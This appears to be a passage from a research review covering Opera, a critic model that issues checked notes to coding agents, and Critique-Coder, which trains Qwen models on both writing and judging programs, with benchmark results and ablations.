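*Opera* (Mei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stronger critic with newer agents and adds more checks on the critic's output. The critic, GPT-5.6 Sol, reviews the agent's work at regular intervals and after certain events, such as a repeated command or a claim to have finished. It can raise only one problem at a time, in a note that gives the evidence, the correction and a fixed condition for considering the problem solved. A second call to the same model checks each note before the agent sees it.

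In one example, an agent working on a web browser ran the existing tests, which all passed. None of them covered the case of a missing folder, where the new function returned a default language when it should have returned nothing. The critic identified the gap and supplied a short test for it, and the agent fixed the function. The agent had failed this task in all three runs without the critic.

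With these notes, Qwen3.8-27B's score rose from 65.9% to 73.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. It rose from 75.3% to 79.3% on 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, and from 32.4% to 41.3% on DeepSWE, a set of long engineering tasks.

Notes also made agents fail some tasks they could solve alone. Mei and colleagues found that stronger agents, compared with weaker ones, used notes to solve more of the tasks they had never solved alone, but also failed more often with notes on tasks they had always solved alone. The team suggests that stronger agents act on advice more readily, whether or not it is right.

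Checking the notes first seems to prevent much of this damage. Turning off the checks on new notes and on claims that a problem was solved cut the gain on Terminal-Bench from 7.9 points to 2.6, and the gain on DeepSWE from 8.9 to 4.5.

The critic doesn't have to be a stronger model than the agent. Qwen3.8-27B gained 6.2 points on DeepSWE when it reviewed its own work in this way. Self-review used extra computation, though, and the team didn't test the agent alone with the same amount.

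### Whether judging programs improves programming

In Critique-Coder, Ruan and colleagues trained Qwen3 models to write programs and to judge them. The reward for writing a program is the share of tests it passes. When judging a program, the model is rewarded if its verdict matches the label from the tests.

Another model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct, wrote the programs to be judged. Ruan and colleagues say this is not distillation because that model is the weaker programmer. It solved 32.2% of the training problems, compared with 43.7% for the 4B student. The student also never copies a critique.

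The labels are loose because a program counts as right if it passes more than 80% of the tests. The team chose this threshold so that slow test runs wouldn't cause correct programs to count as wrong. With 30 tests, a program can fail five and still be labelled right, so `longest_run` would get that label if no more than five of the 30 strings ended with their only longest run. The team also removed long test inputs to save time, which makes it harder to catch programs that are too slow.

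Ruan and colleagues varied the share of judging tasks while keeping the total amount of data fixed. The table gives the 4B model's average scores on five programming tests. The last column excludes one of the five, LiveCodeBench, because the team used it to choose which version of each model to report.

| Share of judging tasks | Average of five tests | Average without LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
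| No further training | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| 0% | 45.7 | 43.0 |
| 20% | 47.2 | 44.3 |
| 50% | 46.2 | 43.8 |
| 100% | 44.5 | 41.4 |

Replacing a fifth of the writing tasks with judging tasks added 1.5 points, or 1.2 without LiveCodeBench. The 8B model gained 1.7 points from the same change. Training only on judging left the 4B model slightly worse than before. In mathematics, Chen, Wang and colleagues found that practice at judging worked about as well as practice at solving. The difference may be because judging a mathematical answer often means working it out, whereas a model can judge a program without writing one.

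Using the model's critiques to choose among its own programs didn't improve its results on LiveCodeBench. For each problem, the model wrote ten programs and critiqued each one 64 times, and Ruan and colleagues kept the program with the most favourable verdicts. They conclude that the training helps the model reason more carefully before it answers, rather than check a finished program. The published scores cover programming and logic puzzles but not the accuracy of the verdicts, so it's unclear how much better the model became at judging.

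Mei and colleagues tested whether a critic's notes can improve the agent permanently. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on successful attempts at 67 tasks that it rarely solved alone. In one version, the 9B model made the attempts while Qwen3.8-27B wrote notes. In the other, Qwen3.8-27B made the attempts itself, which is plain distillation. Before training on the guided attempts, the team removed the notes and rewrote their content as the 9B model's own reasoning, which affected only 4.9% of the steps. The trained models then worked without a critic.

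| Training data | New SWE-Bench Pro tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7% | 23.6% |
| The 27B model's attempts | 39.5% | 7.9% |
| The 9B model's attempts with notes from the 27B model | 38.9% | 25.8% |

On new tasks of the kind used in training, both methods worked equally well. On Terminal-Bench, which uses a different format and different agent software, plain distillation cut the number of solved tasks from about 21 to 7 out of 89, while training on the guided attempts did not reduce the number. Mei and colleagues attribute the difference to the student learning from its own actions, which changes its behavior less than imitating another model does.

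Under that explanation, the notes played a small part in the result. They helped the student succeed on hard tasks, but the student wrote nearly all of the training text. The study doesn't include a version trained on successful attempts that the 9B model made without notes. The model sometimes solved these tasks alone, so enough extra attempts might have produced similar training data without a critic.
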